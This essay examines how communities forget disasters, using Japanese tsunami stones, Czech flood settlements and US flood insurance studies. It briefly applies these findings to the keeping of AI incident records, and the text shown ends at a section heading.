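# How societies forget technological disasters, and what AI incident records can learn

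## What it means for a society to forget a disaster

Communities that live through a flood, a tsunami or an industrial accident usually become more careful for a time, but many later return to their old habits. This return is what people mean by a society forgetting a disaster, and it can happen even where the lesson was carved or written down. The Sanriku coast of north-eastern Japan has examples of both lasting caution and forgetting. For about eighty years, residents of the hamlet of Aneyoshi followed an instruction on a stone not to build below it, and their houses escaped the tsunami of March 2011, according to the museum curator Metoki (目時, 2026) in *A Study of Modern Tsunami Monuments Located in Iwate Prefecture*.

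Taro, a larger settlement nearby, also had a tsunami monument, dating from March 1934, as well as limits on building in the danger zone and a sea wall nicknamed the Great Wall. Murao and Isoyama (2012) traced the location of houses in seven coastal districts, including Taro, and found that the number inside the restricted areas gradually rose after 1934. In 2011 the tsunami broke the wall and devastated the district, but did not reach the monument, which stood on higher ground. According to Metoki's earlier study, *石に刻まれた明治29年・昭和8年の三陸沖地震津波* ("The Sanriku tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, carved in stone"; 目時, 2013), the water carried houses away about as far as a roadside sign marking the flood limit of 1933.

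### Collective, living and cultural memory

Collective memory is a version of a past event that a group shares and uses, as distinct from what each member recalls individually. The idea goes back to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945). According to *Collective forgetting in a changing organization* (Foroughi and Al-Amoudi, 2020), Halbwachs thought that people rebuild the past in light of the present rather than simply retrieving it from storage. To do this, they need what he called social frameworks, which are the thoughts and conventions of a group they belong to. If the group dissolves or loses interest, its members may find a memory hard to recover even though their brains are unharmed.

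Some critics doubt that groups remember anything. Aleida Assmann, in *Transformations between History and Memory*, names the essayist Susan Sontag among them. For Sontag, memory dies with each person, and what is called collective memory is a stipulation that certain events matter and happened in a certain way. That is a good objection to the idea of a group mind, but a weaker one to Halbwachs, who also held that only individuals remember, though they do it as members of groups. If collective memory is partly stipulation, somebody decides what to stipulate and may have an interest in the result.

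Living memory is what witnesses and the people they told remember of a disaster. Jan Assmann's *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity* calls it communicative memory and, drawing on oral history research, estimates that it lasts eighty to at most one hundred years, or three to four generations. Cultural memory rests on texts, monuments, rituals and archives, and it can outlast every witness if people maintain these things and teach newcomers what they are for. Usage varies, and *Japanese stone monuments and disaster memory* (Garnier and Lahournat, 2022) uses "collective memory" only for the oral kind, which tends to disappear with the last eyewitness. A memory trace is anything that reminds a group of the event, such as a stone, a file, a ruin or an often-repeated story.

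Living memory lasts at most a hundred years by Assmann's estimate, but people can stop being cautious much sooner. The inscription at Aneyoshi, which Metoki transcribes, records that the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 both wiped out the settlement, leaving two survivors the first time and four the second. Within 37 years of the first tsunami, people were again living where the water could reach them, and with only two survivors, there were few witnesses to object.

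It is therefore useful to measure behaviour separately. The memory half-life of an event is the time its measured effect on behaviour takes to halve. If the effect starts at *E*₀ and fades at a constant proportional rate, which real effects may not do, it is *E*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* years, where *h* is the half-life. For example, suppose a flood raises the share of insured households by eight percentage points, and five years later the increase has shrunk to four points. The half-life is then five years, and two points should remain ten years after the flood.

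### Record, awareness and action

To say a society remembers a disaster can mean that a record of it exists, that people know about it, or that it affects decisions. Any one of these can be absent while the other two are present, and nearly every combination has occurred on the Sanriku coast.

Records of a disaster can disappear for ordinary reasons. After 1933, the village of Massaki used donations from newspaper readers to set up 28 stones marking how far the 1896 and 1933 tsunamis had reached. By 2008, three years before the next great tsunami, a local museum could confirm only 20. Metoki suspects that because the stones were numerous and plain, residents were less reluctant to remove one that was in the way. A record can also survive but contain no lesson for later generations. Most of the monuments built after the 1896 tsunami commemorate the dead and give a date and the donors' names.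 Practical instructions became common only after 1933, once people had seen that the disaster could happen again.

People can forget a disaster even while its memorial stone still stands. The folklorist Kunio Yanagita, visiting the coast years after 1896, found that the inscriptions were in a learned Sino-Japanese style and that nobody stopped in front of them any more. In Osawa, a hamlet north of Miyako, a stone from 1933 is inscribed with an instruction to gather there after an earthquake. A resident told Metoki that he could not remember anyone ever doing so, and that hardly anybody had joined the yearly evacuation drill recently. After the March 2011 earthquake, someone wrote its date and magnitude on the back of the stone in marker pen. In most places where Metoki conducted interviews, people noticed the old monuments again only after the 2011 disaster.

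Ignorance does not easily explain why people fail to act on a danger they are aware of. In *Markers* (2014), the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency studied the tsunami stones because countries that bury radioactive waste want to know whether a marker can warn distant generations. Japan holds tsunami drills and its public knows well what a tsunami is, yet many towns spread towards the shore after 1945. Fishermen wanted to live near their boats, the economy was growing, and from the 1960s new sea walls made the low ground look safe. The agency concluded that awareness of past events "is not enough for safety" without a habit of acting on it. Its account of people's motives is plausible, but it is based largely on press reports rather than measurement.

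Yoshihama, another Sanriku village, shows that a protective measure can outlast the record of the disaster that prompted it. Its people moved most of their houses uphill after the 1896 tsunami killed 204 of them. The 1933 tsunami killed 17 and destroyed some houses that had been moved but not far enough, as The Japan Times' *Heights of survival* (2011) reports. The villagers then moved those too. They had also carved the story into a boulder that the sea had thrown up, but according to The Paris Review, road builders later buried it under a new coastal road and people forgot it. By then rice paddies covered the old house plots, so the layout of the village still kept houses off the lower ground. But someone who has never heard why the paddies are there has no obvious reason not to build on them.

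These failures call for different remedies. An archive helps when records vanish, but not when a town reads the record and builds by the harbour anyway. That town needs a binding rule or a change in incentives.

### Decay, distortion and suppression

Forgetting also differs by cause. Some of it is passive decay, which nobody intends. In Europe, construction since the Second World War has destroyed many old flood markers, and Garnier and Lahournat add that newcomers and their elected officials often saw no need to preserve markers whose meaning they did not know. Organisations forget this way too. Foroughi and Al-Amoudi spent a year studying a British children's charity with about a hundred staff, which had reorganised itself to win steady public funding. Employees had stopped telling stories they once celebrated, though no manager had set out to suppress them. Some stories had become "unusable"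 because the work they concerned no longer existed, and others "uprooted" because the group that used to tell them had broken up. A single charity cannot show how common this is, but both mechanisms seem plausible wherever teams and products change quickly.

A society can keep the memory of a disaster but accidentally distort its content. In Kawashiro, a hamlet in the same district as Aneyoshi, residents placed a stone at the highest point the 2011 tsunami reached. After road works displaced the stone, residents moved it to higher ground where passers-by would notice it. Metoki notes that it no longer marks the true limit. Journalists introduced a different error when they made Aneyoshi famous. Stars and Stripes' *Tsunami-hit towns forgot warnings from ancestors*, summarising an Associated Press story, called the tablet there "centuries-old", but according to the text on its back, money left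 over from the 1933 relief donations paid for it. The mistake is harmless to anyone choosing where to build, but it presents a rule that people made after two recent catastrophes as ancient wisdom.

Deliberate suppression, or forgetting work, is any activity by those who benefit from forgetting that makes an event less likely to be remembered, or makes people remember a milder version of it. Companies and governments have both done this. The result can look just like decay, so telling them apart requires evidence of an act, such as an order to destroy papers or a settlement that buys silence, or a pattern in the losses. Neglect should lose flattering and embarrassing records at similar rates, so it is a poor explanation if only the embarrassing ones disappear.

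### When forgetting is useful

In a 2008 essay, the social anthropologist Paul Connerton distinguished seven types of forgetting, only some of which are failures. Repressive erasure occurs when a regime strikes its enemies from the record. Prescriptive forgetting is also a public act, but the parties accept it as good for all of them, as when the Athenians ended a civil war in 403 BC by swearing not to hold past wrongs against one another. People also drop memories that would get in the way of a new identity. In structural amnesia, they remember only the ancestors who matter to their present standing, and in annulment, they throw information away because there is too much of it. Planned obsolescence is the forgetting that comes with markets that depend on discarding last year's goods. In humiliated silence, people keep quiet about events that shame them.

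Safety rules go out of date as well. The Sanriku stones erected after 1933 mostly gave one warning sign, a strong earthquake. In 1960 a tsunami arrived from Chile with no shaking beforehand and killed more than 50 people in the city of Ofunato. A monument put up afterwards at Jodogahama, on the same coast, tells people to flee if the tide draws out abnormally, even without an earthquake. Past water heights also became unreliable guides to safety. By Metoki's count, the 2011 tsunami flooded, toppled or broke 26 of 34 surviving monuments in Iwate Prefecture that stand at an earlier tsunami's high-water point. Anyone who climbed only as far as one of those 26 would have been too low to be safe.

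These cases support retiring a rule, but that doesn't require destroying the record behind it. The Athenian oath restricted what citizens did with their memories, but the events remained known. An engineer can also drop an obsolete precaution and keep the file on the accident that prompted it, in case the old conditions return. The case for deletion is stronger when a record exposes victims who want their names removed. Even then, it matters who decides, because someone with something to hide would also argue for moving on.

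### From natural hazards to AI incidents

A river's next flood will probably come down the same valley, so a stone marking a past flood on the bank is in the right place to warn people, and smaller floods remind them of the danger. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that fatal tsunamis have struck Japan about once every 23 years on average. It contrasts this with a buried nuclear waste repository, which should give people living nearby no reminders for thousands of years.

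Most technologies fall somewhere in between. Their failures recur, but the technology changes between accidents, and it can be hard to say whether a lesson about an old version still applies to its successor. A technology also has an owner, who often holds the best evidence about the accident and may lose money or face a lawsuit if others see it. Floodplains have interested parties too, such as landowners and town councils, but none of them can take the river out of use or routinely keep its water levels secret. Ownership also has advantages, because a regulator can order a company to keep records and one repair may reach every copy of a product.

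An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Databases and laws differ in how they define the term, particularly in whether they count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, it is a near miss if a hospital's software ranks an urgent patient as routine and a nurse catches the error in time. The incident record is the stored account of what happened, together with evidence such as logs, transcripts and the version of the system involved. The custodian is the body that holds the record and decides who may read, change or delete it. In many cases, the custodian is the company that built the system.

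Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that opened in 2020, on the argument that AI systems were harming people without any collective memory of their failures, and that companies therefore kept making the same mistakes. Companies may well repeat mistakes, but the claim that they do so because they lack a shared memory needs more support. A developer may know of an earlier failure and release a similar product anyway because the expected profit exceeds the expected cost. In that case, a better catalogue would do little to reduce repeated mistakes unless it also helped customers, courts or regulators raise that cost.

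Evidence for and against the claim comes from several fields. Economists and geographers have tracked house building and insurance after floods, and others have used surveys and experiments to test whether stones and stories change what people do. Accident statistics allow a similar check on companies, while court files and company archives document particular efforts to suppress a memory. For AI, the evidence consists of individual cases, audits of the incident databases, and the new reporting laws. No AI incident database is yet a generation old, so evidence about slow forgetting has to come from older hazards.

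## How soon people build and insure as if the flood had not happened

People rarely write down when they stop worrying about floods, so researchers look at records of where they build and whether they buy insurance. These records cover many places and run for decades or even centuries. But people can change where they build or whether they insure for reasons other than forgetting.

### Nine centuries of Czech settlements

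The longest series comes from the Czech lands. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examines 1,293 towns and villages founded around the time of seven extreme floods, from 1118 to 1845, on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. All but one of the floods were larger than a 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

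For each flood, the researchers compared settlements founded in the generation (25 years) before it with those founded in the first and second generations after it. They measured the height of each settlement's centre above the nearest watercourse. People founded settlements on higher ground in the first generation after a flood, but by the second they were building at about the same height as before it. A statistical model in which height rose and then fell fitted the data significantly better than a straight-line model.

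A settlement's height is hard to interpret alone, because terrain and earlier villages limit where people can build. The researchers therefore placed imaginary settlements at random on the land still free in each period, and repeated this 99 times. Real settlements were almost always closer to the water level than the random ones, both before and after floods. People wanted to live near rivers throughout, and they retreated only a little after a flood.

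The rest of the Czech Republic served as a control region. If the Vltava floods caused the retreat, settlements there should have moved uphill less, or not at all, but they started lower and moved uphill more. Fanta and colleagues reply that many of the same floods hit much of central Europe, including the control region. That is plausible, but it means that comparing the regions cannot rule out other causes that coincided with the floods, such as a war or the opening of new land. The fall in the second generation is evidence against a simple long-term drift into the hills. However, most of the settlements date from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, so the result depends heavily on the last three floods.

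A second test measured more directly whether founders avoided land that a great flood would cover. Among the 252 settlements in valleys with a mapped 100-year flood zone, the share founded inside the zone did not differ significantly before and after floods (*p* = 0.505). Fanta and colleagues still conclude that floods had an effect, because this share grew over the centuries in the periods before floods but stayed roughly flat in the periods after them. Floods may have slowed the growth of building in the zone, but this is much weaker evidence than a drop after each flood would have been. The two tests are compatible if founders built a few metres higher but still within reach of a great flood. The researchers suggest that people knew they should build higher but did not know exactly how far the water had come.

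The study attributes the return to the river to the death of eyewitnesses, but it has no data on who was alive, and the timing fits poorly. Someone who was ten years old during a flood would be between 35 and 60 in the second generation, when people were already building new settlements downhill again. Jan Assmann estimates that living memory lasts eighty to a hundred years, much longer than people took to return. Perhaps the witnesses were still alive but no longer chose the sites, or people stopped listening to them. The study also did not record which villages had flood marks or warning stones, so it cannot show whether those would have helped.

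In the Vltava region, however, the typical height of settlements founded after floods increased over the centuries. This could mean that each flood left people lastingly more cautious, but the researchers point out that later settlers may simply have moved into hillier country.

### Flood insurance in the United States

Insurance data can show changes from year to year. Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods, and householders decide every year whether to buy a separate policy from the federal National Flood Insurance Program. During the period covered by the best-known study, a past flood did not raise a home's premium, so a jump in sales after a flood is evidence of higher demand.

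That study, Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013), followed flood insurance policies per person in American communities from 1990 to 2007. It compared each community with its own level in the year before a flood, and allowed for anything that affected the whole state in a given year. Policies per person showed no trend before floods. They were 8% higher in the year of a flood and 9% higher a year later, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. A town with 100 policies before the flood would have 109 at the peak. In a longer series starting in 1980, the rise was nearly 10% and faded over about 15 years, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016).

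People also responded to floods that they only saw on television. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community, and the effect lasted six years. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also didn't respond more when the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own. They seem to have reacted to the news of a flood without working out what it implied for their own homes.

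People may also buy flood insurance after their friends elsewhere are flooded. In *Social Learning about Climate Risks*, Xu and Box-Couillard (2022) used Facebook friendships to measure how closely American counties were connected to those flooded by Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. According to Insurance Journal's *Study* (2024), they estimate that the storms added 250,000 flood insurance policies in flooded areas over three years, and another 81,000 in areas that had not flooded.

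### A model of learning with forgetting

Gallagher then tested whether householders with perfect memories would behave this way. Suppose that a flood has the same unknown probability *p* every year, and that a householder updates an estimate of *p* by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. After *t* years, the estimate is

E[*p*] = (*S* + *α*) / (*t* + *α* + *β*)

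Here *S* is the number of years with a flood. The constants *α* and *β* represent the householder's initial belief and act like counts of imaginary flood and dry years. Once *t* is large, one more flood hardly changes the estimate. Most American communities have decades of flood records, so a householder who used them all should hardly react to a new flood.

In the version with forgetting, evidence loses weight as it ages. An observation from *k* years ago counts as *δ*^*k* of a new one, where *δ* is usually below 1. *S* becomes the weighted number of floods and *t* the sum of the weights. If *δ* is 0.9, a flood from ten years ago counts about a third as much as one today, and even a very long record counts for only about ten years of new evidence.

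Suppose *α* = 0.2, *β* = 1.8, and a householder with 50 years of records estimates the yearly flood risk at 10%. A new flood raises the estimate to 11.7% with full memory, but to about 17.5% with *δ* = 0.9. After ten dry years, the estimate falls to 9.8% with full memory and to about 7.2% with *δ* = 0.9. The forgetful householder overreacts to the flood and later underestimates the risk.

Actual insurance sales look more like those predicted by the model with forgetting. The full-memory model could not match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline, and it predicted that sales would return to normal about 15 years later than they did. In all the best-fitting versions, *δ* was below 1.

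That does not prove that any individual forgot, because people who remember the flood may have moved away and been replaced by newcomers who did not see it. Gallagher also tried a model in which householders know only about floods since they moved to the county. With the average American migration rate of 5.5% a year, this model could often match the data without assuming that anyone forgot. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to move, newcomers would make up half the population after about twelve years. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with high migration did not differ significantly from the others.

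### When the law requires people to buy insurance

*The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) found a similar rise that ended sooner. The study covered only places where flood insurance is voluntary. The share of homes with insurance rose by 7% in the year after a flood disaster, and the effect was gone after five years. The effect was shorter in inland states, and substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before.

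The restriction to voluntary insurance matters because people in high-risk areas who accept federal grants to repair their homes must buy flood insurance. In Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, the economist Carolyn Kousky reports her finding that purchases rose by a little over 7% after a hurricane passed through a county, and that the effect disappeared within three years. When she excluded the policies that aid recipients had to buy, the rise was only 1.5%.

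Some people who seem to remember a flood and then forget it may therefore be buying insurance because a grant requires it, and dropping it when the requirement expires. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues still found a 7% rise where insurance was voluntary, and the households in Gallagher's study that watched a distant flood on television had no flood damage to claim for. But it is a good reason to be wary of estimates that combine required and voluntary purchases.

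### After Hurricane Sandy

New York is the clearest exception to quick forgetting. Hurricane Sandy flooded large parts of the city in October 2012. In *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, Petkov and Ortega (2024) compared houses inside the official 100-year flood zone with houses up to 250 metres outside it. The storm flooded 87% of the houses inside the zone and 32% of those just outside. Before Sandy, there were about 76 flood insurance policies for every 100 buildings in neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone, and about 26 in neighbourhoods mostly in the strip just outside.

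Insurance rose in both areas in 2013. The increase was gone inside the zone by the fourth year after the storm, but it was still there just outside the zone in 2021, when the data end. The paper describes the increase outside the zone as lasting "a decade or more", slightly longer than the nine years it covers.

Aid rules explain much of the short rise inside the zone. Between 50% and 70% of the extra policies there were a special type that aid recipients had to keep for three years. Outside the zone, almost all of the extra policies were voluntary ones available only to homes with little or no history of flood claims. That increase was concentrated in neighbourhoods where more buildings just outside the zone had flooded. Petkov and Ortega conclude that these residents learned something new, since they had reason to think they were safe until their homes flooded. People inside the zone learned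 little from another flood because they already had official maps and many were required to insure.

Price is another possible explanation. Policies outside the zone cost around $400 a year, but when the special policies inside the zone expired, residents who wanted to stay insured had to switch to regular policies at much higher premiums. Petkov and Ortega acknowledge that these residents may have become just as worried as their neighbours but been unable to afford the insurance. The new draft flood maps that the government released in 2013 could also have prompted people outside the old zone to buy insurance. The researchers found no sign of this in two checks, but do not consider the checks conclusive.

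### New information and reminders

New information plausibly has a longer effect than a reminder. Someone who thought a flood was impossible and then has one has a lasting reason to think differently, since a few dry years do not make the house safe again. Someone who already knew the risk learns little from a flood and mostly just thinks about the risk more for a while. Gallagher's results for television viewers fit this idea, as they learned little about their own homes from the flood on the news and the effect faded. So does his finding that a second flood in the same community produced the same spike and decline as the first. His data do not show which policies were for homes in the flood zone, so his averages may combine a short effect on informed people with a long one on surprised people.

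House prices in Italy fit this pattern less well. Sellers there do not have to disclose flood risk, so a large flood should alert many buyers to the risk. Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues (2025) analysed about 550,000 mortgage-financed purchases from 2016 to 2024 in *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does*. The flood of May 2023 in Emilia-Romagna was the country's largest in twenty years. Within the flooded towns, it did not reduce the price of homes that were at risk but had stayed dry. In New York, similar homes sold for around 8% less after Hurricane Sandy. Italian homes in flood zones sold at a discount only in the regions that flooded most often, and the discount reached 4% in Tuscany.

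Bellaver and colleagues call this historical memory. Their evidence is that young buyers got no discount on homes at risk, while more experienced buyers did. But their young buyers are people under 36 with modest incomes and a government-guaranteed mortgage, so they may differ in bargaining power as well as in how many floods they remember. The study also covers only a little over a year after the 2023 flood.

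The Italian and New York results may differ because the lasting increase in New York followed flooding in places where residents did not expect it, whereas the Italian test covered homes that the water had missed. An owner whose house stayed dry in the worst flood for twenty years might even feel reassured. An unexpected flood may therefore have a lasting effect when people experience it directly. This hypothesis is reasonable, but most of the support for it comes from one storm in one city.

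### The memory equation

Hydrologists have put forgetting into mathematical models of towns on floodplains. In Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, the equation for memory is

d*M*/d*t* = Δ(*t*)·*S* − *μ*·*M*

*M* is the community's awareness of flood risk, and d*M*/d*t* is how fast it changes. Time *t* is measured in average intervals between floods, so *t* = 1 could be ten years on one river and fifty on another. Δ(*t*) is zero except at the moment of a flood, when it makes awareness jump by *S*, the size of the shock. The last term represents forgetting. It multiplies *M* by the constant *μ*, the rate of memory loss, so the community loses awareness in proportion to how much it has left.

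The shock normally equals the share of the town that the flood destroys. If the town responds by raising its levees, people feel safer, so the model multiplies the shock by a number between 0 and 1. This number is smaller when people trust the levees more.

Between floods only the last term matters, so awareness falls exponentially, with a half-life of 0.69/*μ* average flood intervals. After one average interval, the community has 37% of its awareness left if *μ* is 1 and 90% if *μ* is 0.1.

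The more people remember past floods, the further from the river they build, while the economy grows fastest close to the water and shrinks beyond a certain distance. Viglione and colleagues simulated 1,000 random flood histories for each combination of memory, trust in levees and willingness to take risks. Towns with short memories and a high willingness to take risks built by the river, and floods ruined them. Towns with long memories and no trust in levees moved so far away that their economies collapsed. Many combinations in between let a town grow, but for some of these the outcome depended on when the floods came, and a long period without floods early on could ruin the town.

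Long memory does harm in the model partly because the researchers assumed that a town too far from the river must decline. They say the model is for exploring feedbacks, not for predicting or describing real towns. Still, the point is sensible, since a town can lose more through caution than the risk justifies. In *The value of empirical data for estimating the parameters*, Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues (2019) fitted such a model to a real place, the Elbe at Dresden, and argue that this gives an estimate of "societal forgetfulness" that would be hard to get in other ways.

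### What a half-life implies for rare floods

A half-life that seems long to a householder can be very short compared with the time between floods. The table shows the share of an initial effect remaining after different lengths of time, assuming a constant rate of decay.

| Half-life | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 25 years | 76% | 50% | 6% |
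| 50 years | 87% | 71% | 25% |

From the American insurance data, a rough guess is that the response to a flood halves every five years. For the Czech settlements, a half-life of 25 years is probably too long, since the effect had disappeared by the second generation. If the next 100-year flood arrives after exactly a century, almost nothing is left of the response with a five-year half-life, and about 6% is left with a 25-year one.

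Real floods come at irregular intervals. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance of happening again within five years, when people would still have much of their caution. But half the time, the next one comes more than 69 years later. After 69 years, an effect with a half-life of five years would have shrunk to less than 0.01% of its original size, and one with a half-life of 25 years to about 15%. Smaller floods in the meantime could renew the memory, but people could also learn from them to expect only small floods.

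### Remembering the flood and choosing the river

All of this work treats a change in behaviour as a change in memory. The model of Viglione and colleagues explicitly assumes that people who remember a flood will act on it. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge, against their own interpretation, that villagers may have remembered the flood well but decided that living near the river was worth the risk, because people need water every day and a disastrous flood comes only once in several generations.

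Building by the river again after a flood could be reasonable. Suppose the site is worth an extra 2% of a house's value each year because of the water and trade, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that destroys half the house. The expected loss is then 0.5% of the house's value per year, less than the 2% gain. This leaves out the danger to life, which is a serious omission, but on these figures someone with a perfect memory would still build there.

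The balance can also change without anyone forgetting. In the Czech lands, population growth, a shortage of safe land and early industry's need for water could explain why people built more in flood zones from the seventeenth century onwards. These factors do not explain as well why people moved uphill after floods and came back a generation later, unless the pressures happened to rise and fall at the same times. The return to the flood zones suggests that the flood came to matter less to people, but it does not show whether they no longer knew about it or knew but cared less.

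Prices can change behaviour in the same way. In 2021, the US government began to tie flood insurance premiums more closely to each property's risk. Up to 13% of the customers with the steepest increases dropped their policies, according to Claims Journal's *Poorer Americans Dropped Federal Flood Insurance When Rates Rose* (2025). Econofact estimates that the reform raised the number of households leaving the programme each year from 31,000 to 84,000. A higher bill can lead people to drop their insurance even if they remember the flood. *The effects of subsidised flood insurance on real estate markets*, published by the Bank of England, found that floods in England reduced house values by 1.6% before a subsidised insurance scheme was introduced and had no such effect afterwards. A buyer there could know about the flood and still pay full price because insurance was cheap.

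Dropping flood insurance can be reasonable. In the years that Gallagher studied, the programme charged most American homeowners 30–40% more than its estimate of their flood damage, to cover its running costs. Some people who bought a policy after seeing a flood on television may have needed it less than they thought.

Data on where people live can be misleading if the map is too coarse. *Flood Risk, Insurance, and Housing in the United States* found essentially no net movement to the individual plots at risk, although more people have been moving into census blocks in floodplains in recent years. The block figures alone could suggest that people were ignoring past floods. The Czech study is similarly coarse because it represents each settlement by a single point at its centre.

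Behaviour is therefore better evidence of whether people are protected than of what they remember. Gallagher's study comes closest to isolating memory, because the price of insurance hardly changed when a flood hit. But even there, newcomers who had never heard of the flood look the same as residents who had stopped thinking about it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people what they know about past floods as well as record what they do.

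## Whether warning stones and survivors' stories change behaviour

After the March 2011 tsunami, researchers asked Japanese survivors what they had known about earlier tsunamis and what they did when the ground shook. The coast had hundreds of stones marking earlier tsunamis, so the survivors' answers help show whether a durable record is enough to make people act.

### How many stones survived and who obeyed them

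The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded in its 2014 review that most communities did not know about the stones' warnings or ignored them. It named only two villages, Aneyoshi and Murohama, where people were known to have heeded the stones, though it said there might be a few more. In the city of Kesennuma, stones urged people to "choose life over your possessions and valuables", but after the earthquake residents went back to their houses on low ground.

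The review gives conflicting figures for how many stones survived. It first reports that 125 of the 317 stones put up since 1896, about 40%, disappeared in 2011, which would leave 192, or 61%. Later it says that 40% survived.

Even 61% looks too low. Metoki listed 276 monuments and related objects in Iwate Prefecture and found that the tsunami had permanently carried off only ten. It toppled or damaged another 56, and people have since put many of them back up. The agency's count of 125 may therefore include stones that were only temporarily missing.

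Murohama's stone is also a weaker example than it seems. According to local tradition, a tsunami in 869 killed villagers who had fled to a nearby hill, where waves from two directions met. The stone is said to warn against fleeing there. In 2011 the earthquake brought down the village's warning tower, but most residents went to higher ground further away and survived. Metoki examined a stone on Miyato, the island where Murohama lies, that people say marks how far the 869 tsunami reached. It may be the same stone. Its inscription has worn away, so nobody can confirm its age or read a warning on it, but a local priest had continued to explain what it meant. If this is the Murohama stone, residents acted on a story they had heard, and the stone mainly prompted people to retell it.

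### The same instruction beside a sea wall

Two stones with nearly the same wording had opposite results. The one at Aneyoshi is inscribed with a warning not to build below it, and nobody did. A stone at Nakazawahama, in the city of Rikuzentakata, is inscribed "Don't build houses in low land". According to the disaster researcher Sato, in *The Science of Disaster-Related Oral Traditions*, people gradually built houses below it after the 1933 tsunami, probably because a sea wall now stood nearby. In 2011 the tsunami came over the wall, destroyed the houses and killed many people.

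The wall is a plausible explanation because it gave people a reason to think the old instruction no longer applied. But the two places differed in other ways. Aneyoshi had only about a dozen households, and tsunamis had wiped it out twice. As Metoki points out, the ground below its stone also had uses besides housing. Residents kept fishing sheds there, a campsite opened later, and in 1982 a group put up a statue of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of mercy, in memory of the tsunami victims. People went down the hill to work or pray and came back up to sleep. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asks whether residents would have obeyed the stone if they had also had a wall, and there is no way to know.

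Communities with sea walls can avoid disaster. Fudai, a village further north, has a sea wall and a floodgate, and its residents hold a ceremony at two tsunami monuments every 3 March. Metoki reports no confirmed deaths there in 2011 and one person missing. A wall that holds protects everyone behind it, including people who have forgotten why it is there. But people behind a wall may take risks they would otherwise avoid, which puts them in danger if a wave is too big for the wall.

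In Yuriage, a district of the coastal city of Natori, mild tsunamis had much the same effect as a wall. The district had a stone put up after the 1933 tsunami, but the tsunamis that arrived from Chile in 1960 and 2010 did no major damage there. Sato describes a belief that tsunamis do not come to Yuriage. Residents had apparently taken two small tsunamis as evidence that a large one would not happen.

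People outside Yuriage also held this belief. *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Sato and Imamura, 2020) analysed a government survey that asked 12,000 survivors what had come to mind when the earthquake struck. In Iwate, for every 100 people who recalled hearing that no big tsunami had ever reached their area, 137 recalled hearing that one had. The figure was 39 in Miyagi, the prefecture that includes Yuriage, and 22 in Fukushima.

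Sato and Imamura give Iwate some credit for this, because its government issued guidelines on the design, wording and position of tsunami stones after 1933 and Miyagi's did not. But people in Miyagi also had less to remember. According to *An Analysis of Fatality Ratios and the Factors That Affected Human Fatalities*, the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 hardly affected the Sendai Plain, the flat coast where Yuriage lies. People on the plain could have remembered the previous century accurately and still concluded that they were safe.

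### What survivors knew and what they did

Many people who lived near the stones did not know about them. *Awareness and Recognition for Tsunami Monument* (Sato, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2017) found that 35% of respondents in Rikuzentakata had known that the city had tsunami monuments. Fewer than 40% of those, or at most 14% of all respondents, knew what the inscriptions said. People noticed a stone more because of its position and shape than because of its text.

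To find out whether knowledge made a difference, Sato and Imamura used postal surveys of survivor households in two neighbouring cities.

| | Rikuzentakata | Kesennuma |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | November 2016 | December 2017 |
| Questionnaires sent | 1,560 | 2,850 |
| Replies | 357 (22.9%) | 981 (34.3%) |
| Outcome studied | Whether the person evacuated | How soon the person started to evacuate |
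| Link with knowing of past tsunamis | Yes, for 1933 | None found |

Researchers tested 13 possible predictors of evacuation in Rikuzentakata, and their statistical procedure kept two: knowing about the 1933 tsunami (odds ratio 2.6) and often talking at home about disasters (odds ratio 2.0). It dropped knowing about the tsunami stones, taking part in drills and checking a hazard map.

An odds ratio compares the odds of evacuating in two groups, where the odds are the chance that someone evacuates divided by the chance that they do not. The published model implies that about 29% of respondents who neither knew about the 1933 tsunami nor talked about disasters at home evacuated. This rises to 51% for those who knew about the tsunami, and to 68% for those who also talked about disasters at home.

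These differences are large, but the evidence for them is weak. The fit statistics imply that the model used only about 150 of the 357 replies. It classified 61% of people correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Picking the best two of 13 predictors also tends to exaggerate how well they predict. The result for the stones is hard to interpret, because people who knew about a stone probably also knew about the 1933 tsunami. If a stone had taught someone about 1933, the model would count the stone's effect as an effect of that knowledge.

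Few people seem to have learned about tsunamis that way. In both cities, parents were the most common source of knowledge about the 1933 tsunami, while newspapers, books and television were the most common source for the 1896 one. Sato concludes that families pass such stories on for about three generations. Parents who talk about a tsunami can also explain which way to run, which may be why knowing about the 1933 tsunami predicted evacuation in Rikuzentakata and knowing about the 1896 one did not.

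In Kesennuma, knowing about past tsunamis was not linked to how soon people began evacuating. Sato and Imamura suggest this is because fewer people there knew about them. But that alone would not explain it, since those who did know should still have left sooner than their neighbours. It may matter more that the outcome was when people left, because a story could persuade someone to leave without making them leave earlier.

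The Kesennuma model may also underestimate the effect of family stories. People started evacuating sooner if they had expected before 2011 that a tsunami would come, and the model treats this expectation as a separate predictor. An earlier analysis of Kesennuma found that people who knew about past tsunamis were better prepared and more aware of the risk. If family stories created the expectation, the model's estimate for the stories would leave out the effect they had through it.

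### The people no survey can reach

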